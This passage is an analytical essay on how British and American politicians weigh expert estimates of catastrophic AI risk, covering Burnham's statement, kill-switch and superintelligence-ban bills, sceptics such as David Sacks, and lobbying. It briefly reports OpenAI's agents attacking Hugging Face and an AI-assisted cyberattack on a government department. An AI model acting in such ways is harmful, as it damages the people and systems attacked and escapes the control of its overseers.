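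The British government's statement of 30 November 2026 followed the same pattern. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. He had just received a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and read parts of it to a committee of MPs. According to a transcript that one of the MPs published, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the letter reports evidence that AI is speeding up the development of its successors and describes how far this will go as "highly uncertain".

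The letter also described current safety methods as having "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This argument is about the burden of proof and doesn't depend on how likely a catastrophe is. It resembles García Martínez's point that an engineer has to show a bridge will stand, without anyone else having to show that it will fall. A government that reasons this way can ignore the dispute between estimates of 0.38% and 3%. It will need some idea of the risk later, when it decides how much proof to demand and what to give up while it waits.

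Draft laws also leave out numbers. In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs, led by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, proposed an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. According to lgonza's summary, the power would apply when there was a reasonable likelihood of severe, large-scale harm. One minister might read "reasonable likelihood" as 50% and another as 1%, and for harm on this scale, the difference could decide whether they use the power.

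The choice of witnesses at a hearing can skew the evidence legislators get. Andrea credits ControlAI's work with a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. The witnesses named in the report include ControlAI's own staff, Max Tegmark and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, all of whom warn of the danger from AI. A legislator who heard only them would have little idea how low the superforecasters' estimates are.

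Ministers probably hear more in private from the AI industry than from ControlAI. Disclosures that lgonza compiled for late 2024 to the end of 2025 list at least 530 ministerial meetings with AI companies and their allies, and about one with ControlAI. Ministers may still hear warnings from the industry, because some of the best-known high estimates come from those companies.

### Officials who reject the warnings

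In the United States, the best-known official sceptic is David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. In August 2025 he wrote on social media that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that the leading model had been expected to improve itself and leave the others behind, but that the top models were performing at similar levels. In October he accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" as part of a strategy of regulatory capture, meaning that it wanted rules that would favour it over its competitors.

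Sacks's August argument is a legitimate reason for a low estimate because events can count against it. The AI Security Institute's letter is evidence against part of it, since AI companies now use their models to build the next ones, which appears to be speeding them up. But several companies could speed up this way and remain in a close race, and a catastrophe could happen even if the race stayed close.

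The accusation about motives is weaker. Anthropic may well gain from regulation, which is a reason to discount what its executives say but not to think the risk is low. The accusation also doesn't apply to Hinton, who left the industry, or to forecasters who own no part of it.

British politicians have mostly been less blunt. According to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), a reply to questions in the Lords in January 2026 said that people still debate what superintelligence is and whether it is achievable. That comes close to rejecting the question, but the reply also accepted that advanced AI carries risks and said the AI Security Institute was helping to assess them.

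In private meetings, García Martínez met plainer objections. One staffer said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" A parliamentarian thought that if a company were building something unacceptably dangerous, its board would stop it. The staffer was judging future systems by a poor experience with a current one. The parliamentarian was relying on institutions, much as the sceptical forecasters did when they expected companies to keep AI away from critical systems. Someone who accepted everything else in the briefing could still reach a low estimate by this argument. García Martínez answers it by asking whether boards always work perfectly. If they don't, the probability isn't zero, but a board that works 99 times in 100 would still remove most of the risk.

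### Numbers or incidents

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is the strongest candidate for an estimate that influenced politicians. On 11 September 2026, days after he published it, more than 70 MPs and peers sent Burnham a letter asking him to support a ban on building superintelligence in Britain. International Business Times UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026) linked the letter to the Anthropic warnings in its headline.

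The order of events suggests that the estimate didn't start the campaign. The letter supported a bill that ControlAI had drafted and Sobel had introduced on 8 September, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Sobel had already announced the bill in an article for PoliticsHome, where he cited warnings from Nobel laureates, scientists and chief executives, and ControlAI already had 93 supporters at Westminster by May. The estimate helped the letter get attention and may have won it some extra signatures. It didn't persuade the government, which said the bill was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

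Politicians refer to incidents more than to expert estimates. In July, Berger based her argument on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and said she couldn't believe how far down the news she had to scroll to find it. In November, Burnham told MPs that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before.

But the timing also weakens this explanation. MPs proposed the power to shut down AI systems four months before the Hugging Face attack. Ahmed reports that members of the US Congress had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act by the end of July, about a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role. Drafting a bill usually takes longer than that. Burnham had promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency before he made his statement, so the cyberattack may have affected his tone more than his plans.

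Politicians also give the reasons that are easiest to explain. People readily understand the hacking of a benefits department, whereas a conditional forecast with a threshold of 800 million deaths takes several minutes to explain and invites an argument about method. An official could become worried after reading LEAP's figures but talk about the hackers instead. The figures can also influence an MP indirectly, if they alarm a scientist who signs a statement that a campaigner later shows to the MP. To find out how often either happens, researchers would have to ask officials privately for their own estimates, then ask them again after the next expert panel publishes its forecasts and after the next cyberattack.
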